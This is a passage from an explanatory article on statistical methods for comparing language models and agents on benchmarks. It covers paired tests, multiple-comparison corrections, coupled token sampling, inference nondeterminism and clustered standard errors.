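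Wang's other example comes from training. A training curve plots a model's score at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers trained two versions of a coding model, A and B, from the same checkpoint and tested both on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified as training went on. B scored higher than A throughout. But every point on the curves comes from the same 500 tasks, so the curves don't show how A and B would compare on other tasks.

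Wang used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. When Wang drew tasks separately for each model, A often scored higher. When both models were scored on the same draws, B's lead had a z-score of 1.7, which was still not statistically significant. Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the z-score to 3.5.

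Averaging helped so much because the two versions were closely related. In their difference, the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from answer noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about 24% of its original size. When answer noise dominates this much, the plain training curve is also a reasonable guide, but an evaluator has to measure the question noise to know whether it does.

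### A rule of thumb for published scores

Wang also found that the total paired noise was predictable. For two models of similar accuracy p, with one right-or-wrong answer per question,

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)

The standard error of the gap is therefore about the same as the standard error of one model's score. An unpaired analysis gives about twice the variance of the paired one. In the worked example, p(1 − p) is 0.19 for model A and 0.21 for model B, and the paired variance is 0.2075.

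A simple model of question difficulty leads to the same formula. Suppose the two models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so that it is close to 0 or 1 for many questions. Because the models share u, no question noise remains in the difference. Each model contributes answer noise of u(1 − u) on a question, and the total, 2u(1 − u), averages exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution. Real pairs of models have some question noise left, but their total noise stayed close to the formula even on CRUXEval at a low temperature, where question noise was the larger part.

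Kotawala's 40 comparisons, between five open models on four benchmarks, also support the rule. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39), close to the factor of 2 that the rule implies. The factor was almost exactly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores.

With this rule, a reader can judge a published gap from the two scores and the number of questions. But when models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the noise is closer to that of two unrelated models. Two results from one system on SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Fixer, also did not fit the rule, because they differed by a deterministic filter rather than a fresh set of answers. All of Wang's data come from tests with right-or-wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of score. The analysis also assumes that questions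 are independent, which is not true of groups of related questions.

### When a higher average is not a better model

Averaging many answers per question measures a model's expected score on a single attempt. Wang recommends this for most controlled experiments, but gives three examples in which it could mislead.

In the first example, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 90% chance. B is better on a single attempt, but both models score 100% if a user takes a majority vote over many answers and the correct answer is always the most common one.

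The ranking of two models can reverse when they are allowed repeated attempts. Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. A's average is 10% and B's is 50%. If a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer, as in formal mathematics, A will eventually solve everything, while B will remain at 50%. Training that makes a model more consistent can similarly raise its average while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. In a safety evaluation, a low average may therefore understate what a persistent user could obtain.

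In the last example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the other has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about seven points, so the one-point difference is too small to detect. With enough answers per question, it becomes significant, as would any difference that was consistent across questions, however small.

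An evaluator who cares only about larger differences can test whether the gap exceeds a chosen margin instead of zero. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes this indifference margin as the smallest gap that matters in practice. In the worked example with 500 questions, the gap exceeds a two-point margin by three points, which is only 1.5 standard errors. The evaluator could therefore conclude that A is better, but not that it is better by more than two points.

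### What pairing cannot do

Pairing helps little if the models succeed on different questions. In an extreme case, a test has 50 algebra questions and 50 geometry questions, and one model solves only the algebra while the other solves only the geometry. The covariance is then negative, and the paired standard error is 10 points instead of the unpaired 7.1. The larger figure is correct, because the gap between these models depends heavily on the mix of questions. Such cases seem to be rare among language models, which developers train on similar data. Pairing reduced the noise in all 40 of Kotawala's comparisons.

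A smaller standard error also may not change any conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairing reduced the typical standard error of the gap between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3. But before any correction, 5 of the 15 model pairs differed significantly with or without pairing.

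Each pair of models has its own paired standard error, so a leaderboard cannot in general show it as one error bar per model. In the worked example, the separate 95% intervals, 71% to 79% for model A and 66% to 74% for model B, overlap even though the paired difference is significant. Some leaderboards have tried to avoid this problem by comparing every model with one fixed reference model. Wang points out that two models can be very similar to each other but very different from the reference, which would make their error bars far too wide for comparing the two. In practice, Wang found few such cases in the total noise, so one figure per benchmark and accuracy level works reasonably well.

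A paired analysis needs both models' results on each question, and the biggest practical obstacle is often getting them. Every benchmark run produces these results, but according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the overall score. The paper calls for their release as standard practice and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

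*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compares nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the MMLU scores in Meta's report on Llama 3. Results on individual questions were not public, so only unpaired tests were possible. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o on 14,042 questions. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for these models, the paired standard error of that gap would be about 0.26 points and the z-score about 3.1. By the same calculation, all three gaps would be significant in a paired test, even after the correction.

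### Comparing many models

Ranking K models involves K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and each can produce a false positive. Four models give six pairs. If the six tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive among equally good models would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in three of them, but Mandujano Reyes still found a rate of 19% in a simulation with 400 shared questions, almost four times the intended 5%.

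The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false positive rate in the simulation to 4.2%. If the two models in the worked example were among four being compared, there would be six pairs and the threshold would be 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the p-value of 0.014 would no longer be significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results to 5%, so a long list of findings may include a few errors. It suits a broad survey of models better than a decision that depends on every claim being right.

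An evaluator can also begin with a single test of whether the models differ at all. Repeated-measures analysis of variance treats each score as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a question effect and a remainder. It then compares the variation between models with the variation in the remainder. Including the question effect removes shared difficulty, as subtraction does when comparing two models. With only two models, the test is equivalent to the paired test. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, the p-value was 0.0005 with the question effect and 0.013 without it.

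That test does not identify which models differ, so corrected pairwise tests have to follow. Three of the five pairs that were significant before correction remained significant after it. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed model, a more flexible version of the analysis that can handle missing results and groups of questions. In that model, one of the three pairs missed the significance threshold of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034. The first version of the mixed model included an effect for each subject but not for each question, which lost most of the benefit of pairing.

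Recent benchmarks vary in how well they separate leading models. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether agents can look up facts and calculate with them, has 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that was not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.24). *APEX-Accounting* (2026) had only about 160 tasks for each comparison, but 34 of the 36 gaps between nine models were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two were between neighbours in the ranking, including a 1.2-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard error of that gap was about two points, the same as in the worked example with 500 questions, probably because each accounting task's score was an average over several criteria, which varies less than a single right-or-wrong score.

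Kotawala applied a stricter standard than significance, requiring a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, which is the size of effect that a test would detect 80% of the time. Of the 40 comparisons between open models, 11 fell short, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. Every gap above five points passed. With a Bonferroni correction, 14 comparisons fell short. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models fell short, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

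A leaderboard can report this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. The best rank is one plus the number of models significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculated these ranges for 15 models on individual MMLU subjects. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the ranges almost completely overlapped, so the order of the scores meant little. In simulations with tied models, bootstrap ranges with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from corrected pairwise tests.

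These corrections assume that the evaluator looks at the results once, but people often check a leaderboard while tests are still running and stop when the order seems clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 checks along the way. Even with Holm's correction, McNemar's test led to at least one false claim in 30% of the simulations, and a paired z-test did so in 51%. With a single check planned in advance, both rates were below 4%.

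Khosravi and Huo's alternative measures evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler. On each new question, the gambler bets a fixed fraction of their current money that one model will outscore another. If that model is not better, the gambler makes no money on average, and the chance that their money ever grows to 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. Khosravi and Huo combine the winnings across pairs of models to cover the whole ranking, and their method produced a false claim in 1.6% of the same simulations.

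The method has lower power at an early check planned in advance. It also needs many questions to separate models with similar scores. Among the twenty highest-scoring of 395 models on MMLU, it had established the order of only half the pairs after the models had answered half the questions. By the end it had established the order of 99% of the pairs on MMLU's own questions, but their order on new questions would be less certain.

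## Common random numbers: giving both models the same luck

Testing two models on the same questions cancels the shared effect of question difficulty, but each model's answers still vary by chance. An evaluator who controls token sampling can cancel some of this chance variation too by giving both models the same random draws. Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) traces it to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall, and cites Glasserman and Yao (1992) for the finding that its benefit depends on the covariance that the shared draws create.

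Suppose model A answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts and model B on 25%. A computer can simulate an attempt by drawing a number u that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The attempt succeeds if u is below the model's success rate. With a separate draw for each model, the variances add:

Var(A − B) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3975

If both models use the same u, both succeed when it is below 0.25 and both fail when it is above 0.30. Only A succeeds in between. The difference is therefore 1 on 5% of attempts and 0 on the rest:

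Var(A − B) = 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475

Sharing draws doesn't change how often each model succeeds, so the average difference is still five points. But estimating that difference with a standard error of one point takes 3,975 attempts per model with separate draws and 475 with shared ones.

Sharing draws can also increase the variance. If B instead succeeded whenever u was above 0.75, its success rate would still be 25%, but it would fail on the draws where A succeeded, and the variance would rise to 0.5475. Sharing draws reduces the variance only if the draws tend to push both outcomes the same way.

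On a test with many questions, the variance of the difference becomes

Var(A − B) = Var(x_A − x_B) + answer noise of A + answer noise of B − 2C

where x_A and x_B are again the models' long-run average scores on a question. C is the covariance between their answers to the same question, averaged over questions. It is zero when the models draw separately. Shared draws can therefore reduce answer noise, but they leave question noise unchanged.

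### Sharing the draws of a language model

A language model's success on a question depends on many draws, one for each token. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share these draws between models with a method based on the Gumbel distribution. At each step of an answer, the software draws a separate random number U_t for every token t in the vocabulary, which it can calculate as −log(−log u) from a uniform draw u. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability p_t and picks the token with the highest total:

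chosen token = argmax_t (log p_t + U_t)

With Gumbel noise, the model selects token t with probability exactly p_t, so each model on its own behaves just as it would under ordinary sampling. To couple two models, the evaluator uses the same U_t for both at each step.

Suppose model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and model B gives it 0.7, and the only other option is "no". If both models share noise of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", adding it to the log probabilities gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42 for A, and −0.16 and −0.70 for B. Both models answer "yes" because it has the higher total. They give different answers only when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by between 0.41 and 0.85, which happens on 10% of draws. With separate noise, they would differ 46% of the time.

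In that 10% of cases, B always answers "yes" and A "no". This follows from a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose one model picks a certain token. With the same noise, a second model can pick a different token only if the ratio of that token's probability to the first token's is higher under the second model. B gives "yes" better odds than A does, so noise that makes A say "yes" cannot make B say "no".

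Other ways of sharing draws lack this property. One common sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a uniform random draw. A small change in an early token's probability shifts the segments of every later token, so two models can pick different tokens from the same draw even when they assign those tokens nearly the same probabilities. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends maximal coupling, which makes two models agree as often as their probabilities allow. But it needs both models' probabilities at the moment of the draw, whereas Gumbel noise lets the evaluator run the models separately.

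Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces the variance when every answer is one of two tokens and both models give each token a nonzero probability. They also prove it for one-token answers from a larger vocabulary if the models are similar enough, but not for longer answers. Their general formula gives the reduction as twice the covariance between the models' scores. This is exact for a single question, but over many questions the covariance also includes the effect of shared question difficulty, which pairing has already removed.

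### How much coupling saves

Benz and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing two small Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on MMLU's college computer science questions. The models answered each question ten times with a single letter, using new noise each time. Coupled sampling needed 40% fewer answers than independent sampling to estimate the difference between the models' scores with an average error of about 3.4 points.

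For very similar models, coupling cut the number of answers needed for the same precision by up to 75%, which is equivalent to halving the standard error with the same number of answers. The tests included an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compressed copies of it, which store the weights with fewer bits. When two models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated despite the shared noise, so coupling saved essentially no answers.

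Most pairs of models are not near-copies of each other. Among eight models from the Qwen family, coupling reduced the number of answers needed by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions. The proportion was 61% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

Many of these answers were also very short. On the mathematics problems, the models gave a single number with no written reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, scoring by exact probabilities already removes the answer noise, so coupling would be more useful for long answers. But the two models have more opportunities to diverge in a long answer.

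Coupling can also reduce the amount of grading. If both models produce exactly the same answer, the difference between their scores is zero whatever grade that answer would get. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses this to work out which answers need to be graded for a comparison. The saving could be large when experts grade the answers and the models are nearly identical.

### Why win rates change

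Coupling leaves the average difference between two scores unchanged. But it can change a win rate, the proportion of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, because a win rate depends on which answers the judge sees together.

In the example where A succeeds 30% of the time and B 25%, suppose a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise declares a tie. With separate draws, A wins when it succeeds and B fails, which happens 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of the time. B wins 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5% of the time. With the shared draw, A wins 5% of the time and B never wins. A leads by five percentage points in both cases, so the ranking is the same.

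With three models, the models' ranking can change. Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. The table shows how often each model gives the good answer, and its average win rate against the other two.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers, first question | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Good answers, second question | 100% | 90% | 89% |
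| Average over both questions | 70% | 69% | 69.5% |
| Win rate, separate draws | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Win rate, shared draws | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Model 1 comes last with separate draws and first with shared ones. More data would not resolve the disagreement, since these are exact probabilities.

The reversal depends on how the ranking treats ties. Model 1 always gives the good answer to the second question, so it never loses there, but it often ties because the other models usually give the good answer too. A win rate gives no credit for ties. If each tie counted as half a win, the three models would rank in the same order as their average scores, with or without coupling. This works because the answers have only two levels of quality. With more levels, the win rate can depend on the coupling even when ties count as half a win.

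Benz and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. They had GPT-4o compare answers from six Llama models to 500 questions that people had asked chatbots. With separate draws, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% and were statistically tied for first place. With coupled draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first. Ties between their answers rose by 24%. In the Qwen family, coupling also separated a model from its 8-bit copy, but the copy ranked higher.

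The paper suggests that a model's lead under ordinary sampling may be partly due to randomness. But people who compare two chatbots see independently sampled answers, so the ordinary win rate describes their experience better. An evaluator who couples the models should say so when reporting the win rate.

### Why the same seed is not enough

The obvious way to share draws is to give both runs the same seed, the number from which a pseudorandom generator starts. Both runs then get the same sequence of numbers, but they may use those numbers for different purposes.

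*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. In a run without a vaccine, the first random number determines that person 1 catches the disease, the second sets their incubation period, and the third determines whether person 2 is infected. If person 1 is vaccinated and the run uses the same seed, the first number no longer causes an infection, so the simulation needs no incubation period and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 may then fall ill or stay well for a reason unrelated to the vaccine.

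The same thing can happen in a test of AI agents if the environment decides at random whether each tool call fails. If one agent makes an extra call early on, that call uses up a random number, and all the agent's later calls get different luck from the other agent's. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) found that the correlation in outcomes between two runs of an agent-based simulation quickly disappears after the first difference.

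Buffalo and colleagues solve the problem by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

U_event = g(seed, event label)

The function g scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that its outputs behave like independent draws. The label for person 2's infection is the same in both runs, so person 2 gets the same number whatever happened to person 1. Klein and colleagues aligned the draws in a related way, using a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given standard error by more than a factor of ten.

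The researcher has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a patient sees one nurse in the first run and another in the second. The patient has the same luck in both runs if the random draw is labelled by appointment, but different luck if it is labelled by patient and nurse together. Buffalo and colleagues treat this choice as a modelling assumption that software cannot make automatically.

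Event labels are harder to apply to text that a model writes. Benz and colleagues in effect use a token's position in the answer as its label, so the fiftieth token of both answers gets the same noise. But if one answer has an extra word near the beginning, the two fiftieth tokens belong to different parts of the text, and the same noise affects them differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that using identical noise then no longer brings the same benefit.

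Using a single seed for every question can make a model's answers to different questions correlated. The same tokens get the same noise on every question, so if the noise favours the letter B, it does so throughout the test. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. Between passes, the variance in the proportions of A, B, C and D answers was 11.8 times what would be expected if the questions were unrelated. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. The evaluator should therefore use a different seed for each question and give both models the same seed on that question.

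### When the same request gives different answers

Even a correctly shared seed does not guarantee the same answer, because the model's probabilities can change slightly between identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers when the same request about Richard Feynman was sent to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

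The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware divides its sums. An evaluator's results can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main cause of the variation. The more common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

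The researchers rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out these calculations, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, the first version of the new software took 55, and an improved version took 42.

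LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It ran about 34% slower than normal on average in the two faster of three configurations. It also lets users set a seed for each request and generates Gumbel noise from that seed, which is close to what coupling requires. At launch, it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or models split across more than two processors.

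Hardware matters as well. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature zero in 12 setups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size. On the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about nine points across the setups when it used a common 16-bit number format, but was the same in every setup when it used 32-bit numbers.

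Answers from reasoning models are especially likely to diverge because they are long. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point with the 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Using 32 bits throughout roughly doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit calculation and is almost as consistent.

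These effects matter less when the model samples at random and the evaluator averages many runs. Across six setups, the averages of 64 runs on the competition problems had standard deviations below one point. Rounding can still undo coupling, though. Two identical models with the same noise should give identical answers, but a rounding difference early in a long answer can make their answers diverge, just as a real difference between models would.

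Gumbel coupling assigns noise to each token, so both models need the same vocabulary. Models from one family often share a vocabulary, but models from different developers usually do not. Benz and colleagues suggest converting such models to work with single characters, but the conversion is approximate and could change the models' performance.

The evaluator also needs the models' token probabilities or control over the sampler, and commercial interfaces often provide neither. Developers can couple their own models internally, which suits comparisons between a model and a slightly modified version of it. Coupling also helps most in these comparisons.

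### Sharing the environment's luck

When testing agents, an outside evaluator usually still controls the environment, where a tool may fail, a website may impose a rate limit, or a grader may make a mistake. The evaluator can use the same random draws for these events in both agents' runs while each agent samples its tokens independently.

Sakib calls the set of random events in the environment a schedule, and splits the variance of an agent's result on a task into two parts:

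Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

The first part of the variance, σ²_env, comes from differences between schedules. The second, σ²_pol, is what remains when the schedule is fixed, including variance from the agent's own sampling. The difference between two runs of the same agent has a variance of 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate schedules and 2σ²_pol with a shared one. If λ is the environment's share of the total variance, separate schedules require 1/(1 − λ) times as many runs as shared ones for the same precision. When two different agents face the same schedule, the schedule's effect cancels only to the extent that it is the same for both.

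To measure λ, Sakib built a simulated back office where an agent handles customers' orders, refunds and support tickets. Each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. The label for each event contained the tool, the record it acted on and the number of times the agent had already tried that combination, but not the agent's wording, so rephrasing a request could not change the luck. Before training, λ was between 0.33 and 0.38, so separate schedules would need about one and a half times as many runs as shared ones. After training, λ was between 0.44 and 0.53, so they would need about twice as many. Sakib chose the mix of faults to make luck matter, and an environment with fewer faults might show much less benefit.

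Sharing a schedule makes agents easier to compare but makes one agent's average performance harder to estimate. If λ is 0.35, eight runs on a single schedule estimate that average only about as precisely as 2.3 runs on separate schedules. An evaluator who wants to compare the agents and also estimate their averages can use many schedules and give each one to both agents.

### Does less noise mean better training?

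Sakib's main experiment tested whether shared schedules also improve training. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training software rewards each attempt by how it compares with the others. If a tool breaks in one attempt but not in another, the rewards partly reflect luck. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter agent with shared and with separate schedules, three times each, under two kinds of noise: random tool failures and a grader that wrongly failed 10% of successful attempts.

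The plan, which Sakib registered before all but one of the runs, measured learning by the average success rate over training. To meet the criterion, shared schedules had to raise this average by at least three points and improve it in all three pairs of runs. With tool faults, the average gain was 3.7 points (95% interval −0.4 to 7.8), but one pair lost 0.2 points, so the result missed the criterion. With grader errors, the gain was only 0.3 points (interval −2.9 to 3.3), which also missed it.

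Some other results were more favourable to shared schedules. With tool faults, the agents trained on them succeeded on 66.8% of the final test, compared with 61.8% for the others, and were ahead in all three pairs. But three pairs of training runs are too few to establish a modest effect. Sakib therefore calls the result for grader errors inconclusive rather than evidence of no benefit.

Sakib also shows that shared luck can make training noisier while making reward comparisons more precise. The training software adjusts the model in a direction called the gradient, which it estimates from the rewards. In the example, a model chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, eight times per group, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of right actions. Sharing the grader's error reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles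 the variance of the gradient estimate, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

A shared error fails every right action in the group at once. All the rewards are then zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient, so each group gives either its full gradient or none. With separate errors, most groups lose at most one or two rewards and keep much of their gradient.

In the simulated office, sharing reduced the variance of the gradient at all eight stages of training that Sakib checked, by 21% to 30% for grader errors and 40% to 63% for tool faults. However, with tool faults, more than half of the groups with a shared schedule had identical rewards throughout, compared with about 13% of groups without one. The model can't learn anything from such groups, which may offset some of the benefit.

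### Sharing a seed across whole training runs

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, applied the same idea to complete training runs in a simulated economy, where a government of 100 households learns a tax policy. Sharma compared versions with and without a universal basic income. Each of 22 seeds set the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness in training for one run of each version.

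The results of the two versions were strongly correlated across seeds (0.68 to 0.99). When the policy aimed for both economic output and equality, basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, so the effect was no longer significant.

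A correlation of 0.9 makes each run as informative as about ten independent runs, by the same 1/(1 − ρ) rule as for paired questions. Sharma suggests that the correlations were so high because training settled into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determined which one, with or without basic income. An intervention that changed the regime could produce a much lower correlation, or even a negative one. If the correlation were negative, separate seeds would be better.

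An evaluator can check whether sharing random numbers reduces variance before committing a large budget. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) studies language agents by replaying a task from a saved point with different actions. It measures the covariance between the replays on development tasks and uses the result to choose which random numbers to share.

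## When observations are not independent

The standard errors so far treat each question as an independent draw from a population of questions, but many tests draw their questions in groups. DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions on each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get most of its questions wrong. MGSM contains the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and a problem that is hard in German is usually hard in Thai.

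Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Evaluators create clusters when they ask the same question in several ways or run the same task repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asks each of 30 questions in six paraphrases to detect changes in how a model responds to human oversight. A test of an AI agent may include 20 runs of each of 50 tasks. Results in the same cluster partly duplicate one another, so the 180 paraphrases or 1,000 runs provide less information than the same number of independent observations. An analysis that treats them as independent usually gives too small a standard error and too many false positives.

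### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a correction that social scientists developed for this problem:

clustered standard error = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The triple sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster. A pair adds a positive amount if both scores are above average or both are below, and a negative amount if they are on opposite sides. When scores within a cluster are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel, leaving approximately the usual standard error. When all scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

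Suppose a model answers 100 questions about 50 passages, two on each, and gets half of them right. It gets both questions right on 20 passages, both wrong on 20, and one of each on 10. With an average of 0.5, each cross-term is +0.25 if the two results match and −0.25 if they differ. Each pair is counted in both orders, so the 40 matching passages contribute 80 × 0.25 = 20 and the other 10 contribute 20 × −0.25 = −5. The total of 15, divided by 100², adds 0.0015 to the usual variance of 0.0025, which raises the standard error from 5.0 to 6.3 percentage points.

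Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The variance grows with the square of the ratio, so the 9,622 questions in DROP gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H is also a reading test, but it has only three or four questions per passage, and scores within a passage were less alike. Miller considers the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests too narrow because the questions are clustered. In simulations with 250 clusters, Mandujano Reyes found average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1. The ratios were highest when the clusters were largest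 and most strongly correlated.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the formula to the differences between two models' scores. If a difficult passage lowers both scores equally, its effect cancels and the differences may be only weakly clustered. If only one model misreads the passage, the differences on all the questions about it will tend to favour the other model, so correcting for clustering still matters.

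### How much a cluster is worth

The correction is simpler when all clusters are the same size. Let m be the number of observations in each cluster and ρ the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. If each observation has variance σ², each covariance is ρσ², and

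variance of a cluster total = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the observations were independent, the variance would be mσ². Clustering multiplies this variance by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. In the example with two questions per passage, ρ is 0.6 and the design effect is 1.6.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks 20 times each, and ρ is 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so the 1,000 runs give the same precision as about 116 independent runs (1,000 / 8.6). If the agent succeeds half the time, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent runs.

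More runs of the same tasks would add very little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 50 / 0.4 = 125 independent runs. The same 1,000 runs spread over 100 tasks, with ten runs each, would be worth about 217.

For repeated runs, ρ is question noise as a share of total noise. In Miller's example of evenly spread success probabilities, this share is one third. Four answers to each of 100 questions therefore give the same precision as 200 independent answers, so the standard error is again 3.5 points. When every question has the same number of runs, averaging each question's runs first gives essentially the same result as using the clustered formula.

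The share ρ can be much higher for agents. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each, and it nearly always either solved a task on all five attempts or failed it on all five. As a result, ρ was about 0.93, and the 250 runs gave about as much information as 53 independent ones.

Large clusters can also cause serious errors even when the correlation within them is tiny. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), points out that the number of cross-terms in a cluster grows with the square of its size. With 1,000 observations per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11.

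The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. If an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of five questions about a passage, all 50 answers should therefore be in one cluster. A claim about a training method requires clustering by training run, because the same randomness in training affects every answer from a trained model.

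### When the claim is only about these tasks

The correction does not apply if the evaluator only wants to know how often the agent succeeds on the 50 tasks in the test. As with any fixed set of questions, only answer noise then counts. With ρ at 0.4, answer noise is 60% of the variance:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.012

The standard error is thus 1.2 points if the estimate is for these tasks only, and 4.6 points if it is for similar tasks in general. Treating all runs as independent gives 1.6 points, which is wrong in both cases.

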